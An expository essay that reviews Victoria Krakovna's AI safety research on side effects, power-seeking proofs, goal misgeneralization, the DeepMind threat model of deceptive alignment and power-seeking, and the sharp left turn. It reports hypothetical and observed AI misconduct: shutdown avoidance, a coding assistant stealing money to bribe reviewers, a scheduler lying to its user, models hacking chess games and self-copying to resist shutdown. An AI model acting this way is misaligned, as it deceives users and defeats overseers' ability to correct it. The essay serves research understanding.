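### Side effects as lost future tasks

The 2018 penalty worked in gridworlds, but its formula was somewhat ad hoc. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) derives a similar penalty from a reason to care about side effects: people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. For example, an agent that has broken the vase can't later put flowers in it.

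The method gives the agent an extra reward for being able to complete future tasks, averaged over many possible tasks. Each task is to reach some goal state, and a goal n steps away is worth γⁿ, where γ is a discount factor below 1. This reward alone brings back the sushi problem, because a future task might involve the dish. The paper therefore adds a reference agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. If the main agent needs n steps to reach the goal and the reference agent needs n′, the task is worth γ^max(n, n′), so the main agent gets credit only once both agents could have reached the goal.

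If the reference agent is five steps from a goal, an agent eight steps away gets a reward of γ⁸, less than the γ⁵ it would get for doing nothing. An agent three steps away still gets only γ⁵, so it gains nothing by making the task easier. If the reference agent can't reach the goal at all, an agent gets no reward for the task, however close it is to the goal.

The paper defines an agent as having an interference incentive if, with no task to do, it could get more reward than by following the baseline policy. It proves that the method creates no such incentive in deterministic environments, where the incentives are the same as under relative reachability. In practice, the change is that the baseline now runs from the start, as in Krakovna's post. Random events are harder to handle. If a visitor knocks over a vase 10% of the time, the agent should accept the broken vase in exactly those cases,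 and it is unclear how to compute this outside a simulation.

In the environments where it could run, an exact version of the method avoided every side effect and never interfered with the sushi. A simpler reward for keeping actions reversible failed whenever the task itself required an irreversible action. The exact version ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. A neural network approximation could handle that puzzle but caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

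### Impact measures by 2026

Researchers still use these ideas, mostly as parts of other designs. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) describes an agent that predicts the effects of its actions in various situations and compares them with the stepwise baseline. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility but adjusts the penalty's weight while the system runs, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. This is a better way to choose β than trying eight values in a gridworld. The inaction baseline has a related use in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), which compares it to a reference value for judging how badly a system performs.

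The methods have been harder to apply directly to advanced agents. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that existing measures require the agent to observe the state of its environment, which isn't possible when that environment is complex and open-ended. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that the future-task method protects the agent's own options. The objection is similar to Turner's point about the distant vase, and it matters more when the agent could hurt a person without making any of its own tasks harder.

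Researchers have mostly looked for unwanted changes by language model agents during evaluation, as *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) explains. One such test, ToolEmu, uses a language model to imitate the agent's tools so that risky actions have no real consequences. Another example in the 2018 paper was an agent that should remove a computer virus without deleting files unnecessarily. Such side effects have become a more practical problem now that language model agents handle real files.

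### Optimization in the Game of Life

All of this work treats the agent as separate from its environment, with a fixed list of actions, but real AI systems are part of the world they act on. Krakovna and Ramana Kumar try to define optimization without that separation in their 2021 post *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*. They use Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid in which every cell is alive or dead and simple rules determine each cell's next state. An "agent" here is a pattern of live cells, and its environment is the surrounding pattern.

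The post defines two properties, both adapted from an essay by Alex Flint:

- A pattern is *robust* for a target if the board reaches the target from every surrounding in a given set. An eater, for instance, is a pattern that absorbs certain moving patterns called gliders and returns to its original shape, so in those surroundings the board ends up empty except for the eater.
- A pattern is *retargetable* if a small change makes it robust for a different target. A pattern that works as a computer is retargetable, because a new input makes it produce a new output.

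A system looks more like an optimizer if it reaches a small target from a large set of surroundings. Krakovna and Kumar considered measuring these sizes by counting cells or patterns, or by complexity, but found no satisfactory method and left the question open. They also first counted the empty board as an optimizer, because a few stray cells on it die out. They withdrew this example after realizing that the same is true of the empty area around any finite pattern, which would make every finite pattern an optimizer.

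The two properties can also conflict. If a small change to a pattern's input can give it a new target, then surroundings that change the input can also change the target by accident. Life may also be poorly suited to studying robustness, since most of its patterns disintegrate after a slight disturbance. One commenter noted that nobody knew whether any pattern could recover from a change to any single cell.

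### Power-seeking after training

Retargetability also has a role in Krakovna's work on power-seeking, a step in many accounts of AI catastrophe. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and proves that in many environments, most reward functions favor actions that preserve power, such as avoiding shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended the result to agents that don't act optimally, as long as rearranging the rewards can redirect their choices.

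Both results concern most *possible* reward functions, but developers don't pick a reward function at random. They train an agent to do something useful, which rules out many goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar asked whether agents trained this way would still tend to seek power.

They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behavior in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both compatible goals. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent trained on a correct objective stays capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

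The proof concerns an agent in a new situation, from which it can't get back to any state it saw in training. It can shut down, which leads to a final state it visits only once, or do something else. All rewards are zero or positive. The argument then goes as follows, with numbers added for illustration:

1. Take a compatible goal that favors shutdown. Suppose the final state is worth 10 and staying in a certain room is worth 0.5 per step. If the agent's discounting makes an unlimited stay equivalent to 10 steps, the room is worth 5 in total, so the agent shuts down.
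2. Swap the two rewards. Shutdown is now worth 0.5 and the room is worth 100, so the agent avoids shutdown.
3. The agent saw neither state in training, so the swapped goal is compatible with training too.

If there are n such rooms, every goal that favors shutdown has n counterparts that favor avoiding it. At least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals then lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90% for 9 rooms and 99% for 99. The less the agent discounts the future, the more rooms qualify.

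Krakovna and Kramar go from a claim about most goals to a claim about what an agent will probably do by assuming that the agent learns a goal and that training selects it at random from the goals compatible with training. They list both as simplifications, along with non-negative rewards and a new situation that shares no states with training. The reward assumption matters because an agent that kept losing reward could prefer shutdown to stop the losses. The count of goals also depends on there being a single final state.

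Turner, whose theorem the proof uses, objected in the comments that real training doesn't work like this. He described a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. In new mazes, it tended to go to that corner and then look for cheese. Almost none of the goals compatible with its training would produce this behavior, because most of them assign arbitrary rewards to situations that didn't occur in training. He regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on his power-seeking theorems. He repeated that regret in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) and blamed the mistaken idea that reinforcement learning produces agents that maximize reward.

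Krakovna agreed that learning a goal from the compatible set is a strong assumption that might not hold. She said the result wasn't meant for language models, but some version might apply to those fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. She also pointed out that the paper tries to predict only that an agent will tend to avoid shutdown in a new situation, not everything it will do there. Turner accepted that this follows from the assumptions but disputed that they describe trained systems. He still thought power-seeking was reasonably likely for other reasons.

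His objection to choosing a goal at random is convincing, and CoinRun supports it. The agent learned one of two sensible goals, whereas a random draw would nearly always have produced a goal unrelated to coins or the ends of levels. The proof does show that good behavior in training can't by itself rule out shutdown avoidance later. But how likely shutdown avoidance is depends on which goals training tends to produce, which the theorem does not establish.

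Philosophers have raised broader doubts. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, argues that such theorems don't establish a strong enough claim to support the case that power-seeking AI is an existential threat. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power helps with many goals, but points out that often none of an agent's options clearly gives it more power than the others, in which case the idea can't be used to predict what the agent will choose. Shutdown is an easier case because an agent that has been switched off can do very little, but a result about shutdown doesn't automatically extend to gaining money or influence.

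## Her arguments about the risks of advanced AI

Power-seeking is one step in a larger argument that Krakovna has been revising since 2015. At that time, skeptics often dismissed the risks of AI by rejecting the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines until they far surpass human intelligence. Krakovna (2015), in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, replied that even if she knew an explosion was impossible, she would still expect general AI, meaning systems able to do most tasks that people can, to threaten humanity's existence. She thought an explosion fairly likely but not inevitable.

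Krakovna gave six reasons for concern about advanced AI. Companies and governments gain from building the most powerful systems they can, as fast as they can, and human ability is probably not the upper limit for those systems. A system with almost any goal has reason to protect itself and acquire resources. Optimization has unintended results: an evolutionary algorithm meant to design an oscillator instead made a crude radio, which picked up a signal from nearby computers. Common sense and ethics are hard to write in code. Even a system that understood human values perfectly might not adopt them, just as people understand what evolution selected for and still eat sugar. A system with internet access could copy itself onto thousands of computers and become very hard to shut down.

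Some of these reasons have held up better than others. Language models absorb much common sense from text, so the difficulty of coding it by hand matters less, and the harder question is whether a system acts on what it understands. Krakovna expected many researchers to skip inconvenient precautions, such as keeping a nearly general system offline, and developers now routinely connect their models to the internet. She also wrote that advanced systems would develop drives like self-preservation by default, whatever their design. By 2023 she was more cautious, and told AI Impacts that the evidence for power-seeking was quite uncertain.

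In the 2015 post, Krakovna also considered the argument that progress would be slow enough for people to stay in control if there were no intelligence explosion. She doubted that governments and universities could keep up with a system that reached human level over months or even years.

### Lessons from the pandemic

Takeoff speed is how fast advanced AI arrives. Krakovna uses the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's definition, in which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even in a slow takeoff the world economy would grow much faster than it ever has. The supposed advantages of a slow takeoff are that people could learn from earlier problems, act on warning signs and agree in time that the danger is serious.

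In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (May 2020), Krakovna argues that the pandemic offered all three advantages of a slow takeoff and that most institutions wasted them. Governments had experience with SARS but didn't adapt its lessons to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Western countries had at least a month's warning from China, but most failed to stock up on protective equipment. As late as March, many people still called the virus overblown. She concludes that unless institutions improve, a slow takeoff may not be much safer than a fast one.

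Rohin Shah, who now leads artificial general intelligence (AGI) safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, made the main objection in the comments. He expected the causes of misalignment to stay much the same as systems became more powerful, so researchers could find solutions in weak systems and prevent dangerous ones from arising, whereas governments can only limit the damage from a pandemic. Most institutions also acted within about two months, which was too slow for the virus but would be fast enough if the important decisions about AI took years.

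Shah first added that the pandemic had brought many new problems, but conceded to another commenter that governments had failed at familiar ones too. Krakovna agreed that the analogy was imperfect. She called the pandemic a minor update to her view of AI risk, which seems about right for a single case. In a later review she still endorsed the comparison, but added the hopeful example that governments reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, so institutions may improve with practice. Shah's objection depends on whether weak systems reveal the problems of strong ones, which was the subject of much of Krakovna's work in 2022.

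### Components and enablers

In her June 2022 overview of alignment research, Krakovna shortens the Goodhart post's chain of specifications to three: the designer's wishes, the implemented objective, and the objective that the system's behavior reveals. Alignment has two components. *Outer alignment* means that the implemented objective matches the designer's wishes, and *inner alignment* means that the system's behavior matches the implemented objective.

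In one example of an outer alignment failure, human raters were supposed to reward a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball, but the hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. According to the overview, the most promising approach for tasks that are even harder to judge is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise AI. In one version, an agent learns to imitate a person's judgment. The person then works with that agent as an assistant, a new agent learns to imitate the pair, and the process repeats. This works only if people can divide a hard task into parts they can delegate. In another version, two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, on the assumption that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood.

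The enablers support work on these components. One is interpretability, which could reveal an undesired goal before the system acts on it. Another is the study of bad incentives, in which Krakovna includes specification gaming and her own research on side effects and power-seeking. A third is foundational work on questions such as what makes something an agent. She was somewhat pessimistic that researchers could get a model to report honestly what it knows without progress on such foundations, though she hoped to be wrong.

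### Goal misgeneralization

The CoinRun agent's running past the coin was a failure of inner alignment. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which Krakovna co-wrote, defines such failures more exactly, using two simpler ideas. A system is *capable* of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well. Its behavior is *consistent with a goal* if the system does well at that goal without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new situation, the system is capable of the intended goal but its behavior is consistent with a different one. The definition doesn't require the system to want anything or to represent a goal internally.

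In their main example, an agent in a simulated 3D world must visit colored spheres in an order it doesn't know. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot sometimes visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it. The experimenters then replace the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visits them in a wrong order. The agent follows this bot too and keeps losing reward, although it can observe the losses and could start exploring. It still moves skillfully around obstacles, but it is pursuing the goal of following its partner rather than visiting the spheres in the right order.

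A competent agent with the wrong goal can do worse than an incompetent one. Acting at random would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1 here, while following the anti-expert earned a large negative reward. The agent got stuck when the experimenters turned its view upside down. That was also a failure to generalize, but not goal misgeneralization, because the agent no longer acted coherently.

A faulty reward function causes a different problem and needs a different remedy. The boat that circled for points was doing what its reward function favored, so its designers needed a better one. In the sphere task, the reward function was already right, and the agent lost points for its mistake. But following the expert and finding the right order had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward did not favor learning one goal over the other.

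The natural remedy is to train in situations where the two goals conflict. In another of the paper's environments, an agent collects apples and picks up shields against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, and in longer episodes it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes also experienced time without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes. But designers can't vary everything in training. In a hypothetical example from the paper, an AI scheduler trained before 2020 learns to book restaurants because its user likes meeting friends there. It keeps booking them during the pandemic and falsely tells the user that vaccinated people can't catch the virus.

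Shah and colleagues built many of their examples to demonstrate goal misgeneralization, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it happens. InstructGPT, a deployed OpenAI model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, is a possible but ambiguous case. It gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store, and may have learned to be informative even when the information was harmful. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they might have approved of the advice, in which case the fault was in the feedback. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, asked readers to submit more cases to a public spreadsheet. Krakovna told AI Impacts that the evidence for goal misgeneralization was weaker than for specification gaming, and that it showed only how systems behave, not what goals they hold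 internally.

### From a wrong goal to a catastrophe

In *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022), Krakovna collected the team's posts on how such failures could become catastrophic. She and seven colleagues compared existing threat models, meaning step-by-step accounts of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. They sorted the models by technical cause (specification gaming, goal misgeneralization or both) and by the path to disaster, which runs either through the interaction of many systems or through one misaligned system that seeks power. Their own model combines both causes and ends in misaligned power-seeking:

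1. Developers reach general AI mostly by scaling up language models and fine-tuning them with human feedback.
2. The model acquires an unintended goal, because the feedback is flawed or because it fits several goals. The team expected slightly more of the risk to come from the second problem.
3. The model pursues this goal coherently in new situations and understands that it is an AI system in training. Fine-tuning makes this more likely than text prediction does, because its tasks reward planning.
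4. The model seeks power because power helps with its goal. Deceptive alignment follows, since people would correct a model that openly pursued the wrong goal.
5. Interpretability tools don't expose the deception, and decision-makers don't understand the warning signs in time.

The team presented this as the most likely route if AI causes an existential catastrophe, but was unsure how likely it was. *Goal Misgeneralization* tells a story along these lines about a coding assistant that learns to get people to click "merge" on its changes. At first it does this by writing good code, but later it steals billions of dollars to bribe them. Shah and colleagues call the story quite implausible as written, but know of no technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

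*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the same two causes but counts reward tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralization, whereas Krakovna and Kumar classed it as an implementation problem.

Steps 3 and 4 are the least certain. *Threat Model Literature Review* lists the limited evidence for emergent power-seeking as a weakness of one account it reviewed. In a later comment, Krakovna still endorsed the combined model but remained unsure whether language models would become goal-directed enough for deceptive alignment. She told AI Impacts in 2023 that there was no convincing evidence so far of goal-directedness in language models. Developers have since trained language models to work as agents on long tasks, so that remark looks dated. Still, persistence at a task a user assigned is weaker evidence for step 4 than persistence at a goal nobody assigned would be.

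### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of superhuman AI, gives a more pessimistic account. He predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's capabilities suddenly generalize while its alignment does not. Krakovna found the original description vague, and her colleagues interpreted it in different ways. In two posts from August and November 2022, she and several of them divided the prediction into three claims.

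**Capabilities generalize far.** The system becomes good at many tasks that nobody trained it for. This matters because nobody will train a system specifically to disempower humanity, so it would have to acquire the necessary skills some other way. The posts suggest that this could happen if much of the system's learning takes place outside the training process, as human culture developed much faster than human genes. For example, a model might write notes to itself and accumulate knowledge until older safety methods no longer work. More alarming versions of the claim add that all the capabilities generalize at the same time, that they do so abruptly, or both. An abrupt change could occur if many skills improved steadily but the system couldn't use them until it gained one missing skill, such as understanding its own situation.

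**Alignment techniques that worked on earlier systems stop working** on the new one, because it gets its abilities in a new way or is far more capable. The November post therefore proposes aligning the model before the transition and relying on it to preserve its goals. Developers would search for a model with beneficial goals and restart whenever they found harmful goals or signs of deception. They would let the model learn about its situation only after it had good goals, since a model with bad goals could use that knowledge to deceive them.

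A commenter objected that the model might keep its goals and still become dangerous, because those goals might have coincided with what people wanted only while the model was weak. Krakovna agreed that this was a significant challenge, and replied that a model sufficiently committed to being helpful would ask people how to extend its goals to unfamiliar situations. That may be true, but it assumes that developers have already achieved most of what alignment is supposed to achieve. One reason for doubt listed in the post is that such models may be very hard to find.

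Humans might fail to intervene, either because the transition happens too fast for them to notice or because they notice but make too little progress on alignment in time. The pandemic comparison is most relevant to this point.

In her later review, Krakovna wrote that the DeepMind threat model depends on the first and third claims but neither of the optional additions. It probably also depends on a weak version of the second claim, because deceptive alignment requires some technique to fail, such as an interpretability tool that misses deceptive reasoning. But she expected most such failures to have more ordinary causes than the techniques being fundamentally inadequate. The danger she describes is therefore compatible with gradual progress, as was the danger she described in 2015.

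### The survey on "AGI ruin"

In June 2022, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky made an even broader case for pessimism, listing 43 arguments that general AI would probably kill everyone. Krakovna asked members of DeepMind's alignment team for their opinions of the arguments and published their answers that August in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Eight people responded anonymously. At about that time, she counted 20 to 25 full-time staff on the company's two alignment teams.

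Respondents rated each argument on a scale from agree to disagree and could add comments. Some based their answers on the original arguments and others on short summaries, though all had read the original list at some point. The table shows some of the results.

| Yudkowsky's argument | Response |
|---|---|
| An unaligned superintelligence could easily take over | Broad agreement |
| Training on a correct objective doesn't ensure that the system pursues it | Broad agreement |
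| Accepting correction is unnatural for a system that reasons about consequences | Broad agreement |
| The world can't simply decide not to build AGI | Divided |
| Capabilities will generalize further than alignment | Divided |
| Someone must perform a "pivotal act" that stops others from building unaligned AGI | Broad disagreement |
| Humanity has no plan, and a surviving world would have one | Broad disagreement |

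The team disagreed partly with the framing of the pivotal act, the idea that a small group must end the period of acute danger with one drastic move. They accepted that this period has to end somehow, but saw cooperation between AI companies, regulation and steady research as alternatives. Their answers show that they shared many of Yudkowsky's technical worries but not the conclusions he drew from them.

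Krakovna pointed out that people often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how much it added to the risk, and that a single rating can't separate the two. Several respondents marked "mostly agree" and then called the argument misleading.

She reviewed the survey for LessWrong's retrospective on posts from 2022, which announced its results in February 2024. She guessed that the team's opinions were about the same or had moved slightly toward disagreement, but she hadn't repeated the survey. Progress on governance had made her somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation. She also thought that models' ability to deceive lagged a bit behind their usefulness for alignment research, but warned that this could change. Reasoning models later hacked chess games and made up missing data, which is a reason to read her comparison as describing only the models of 2023.

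### The DeepMind strategy

In March 2023 Krakovna and Rohin Shah published an outline of the team's plan, based on a talk she had given. They picture training as a path through a space of possible models that, by default, leads to capable but misaligned ones. The plan is to find points where training goes wrong, for example by rewarding deception, and redirect it there. Developers have some advantages at this stage, since they choose the model's data and can restart training. A commenter replied that the model has to succeed only once. Shah didn't expect any single misaligned system to be able to take over, but thought a large number together might.

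The outline uses Krakovna's components and enablers. Like OpenAI's plan of the time, it relies on scalable oversight, but it is based on less confidence that the components will work by default, so interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities matter more. The methods don't have to withstand a misaligned superintelligence, because they are meant to work before one exists. This makes the plan more feasible, but its success depends on noticing the problem early.

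A much longer DeepMind paper from April 2025, with Shah as lead author and Krakovna among the co-authors, broadened the strategy to cover people who deliberately misuse AI. It also added monitoring and access controls as a second line of defense against misalignment, to limit the harm even if training has produced a misaligned model.

Shah has remained more optimistic than many of his peers. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, recorded in December 2025, he said he expected to see problems coming and to be able to work on the underlying challenges in advance. He said there is no particularly compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment is the default, but that the arguments make it plausible enough to justify a large effort. He took a similar position in the 2020 exchange about the pandemic.

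### Persuasion, probability and a pause

Krakovna wrote two short posts in 2023 about how to explain these risks. In March she argued that people no longer need to appeal to the distant future to justify work on alignment, because general AI might arrive within the lifetimes of people alive today. Appeals to future generations can backfire, since listeners who care mainly about the present may conclude that the problem isn't theirs. The post updates her 2018 case for an alliance between researchers who work on near-term and long-term problems, because the long-term problems now seemed much closer.

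In the second post, published on LessWrong on August 11, Krakovna recommends talking about "capabilities" instead of "intelligence". People disagree about what intelligence is and often associate it with consciousness, whereas the risk depends on what a system can do. As in 2015, she was trying to keep a distracting concept out of the discussion. The advice is sound for public debate, although capabilities alone don't determine what a system will try to do.

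In 2023, Krakovna told AI Impacts that there was around a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction over the next 15 years, with misaligned power-seeking as her central threat model. She based her view of the risk roughly 60% on conceptual arguments and 40% on empirical examples. *Threat Model Literature Review* describes a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who multiplied the probabilities of six claims and got a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. The team suspected that this method gives answers that are too low, because people rarely assign a claim nearly 100% even when they should. Krakovna's figure is a personal judgment, and her doubts about goal-directedness suggest that it could rise or fall a lot.

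Krakovna signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In a LessWrong comment from late 2025 or 2026, she called this "a bit premature" in hindsight. She still opposed a race to AGI and supported regulation that would make it easier to coordinate. But she thought a pause might well be more useful later, when there would be stronger evidence of misalignment and automated researchers could help use the time, and that calling for one too early could use up the political will. She expected a future, conditional pause to be much easier to get adopted than an immediate one.

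This is hard to reconcile fully with her 2020 post, where she warned that responding in time means acting before there is a consensus and risking seeming to overreact. A conditional pause would resolve part of the conflict if governments agreed on the conditions before anyone met them. Some of the evidence could come from work like her own. In 2026 she and her colleagues published tests of whether Google's Gemini models tend to scheme, meaning that they covertly pursue goals their developers didn't intend.
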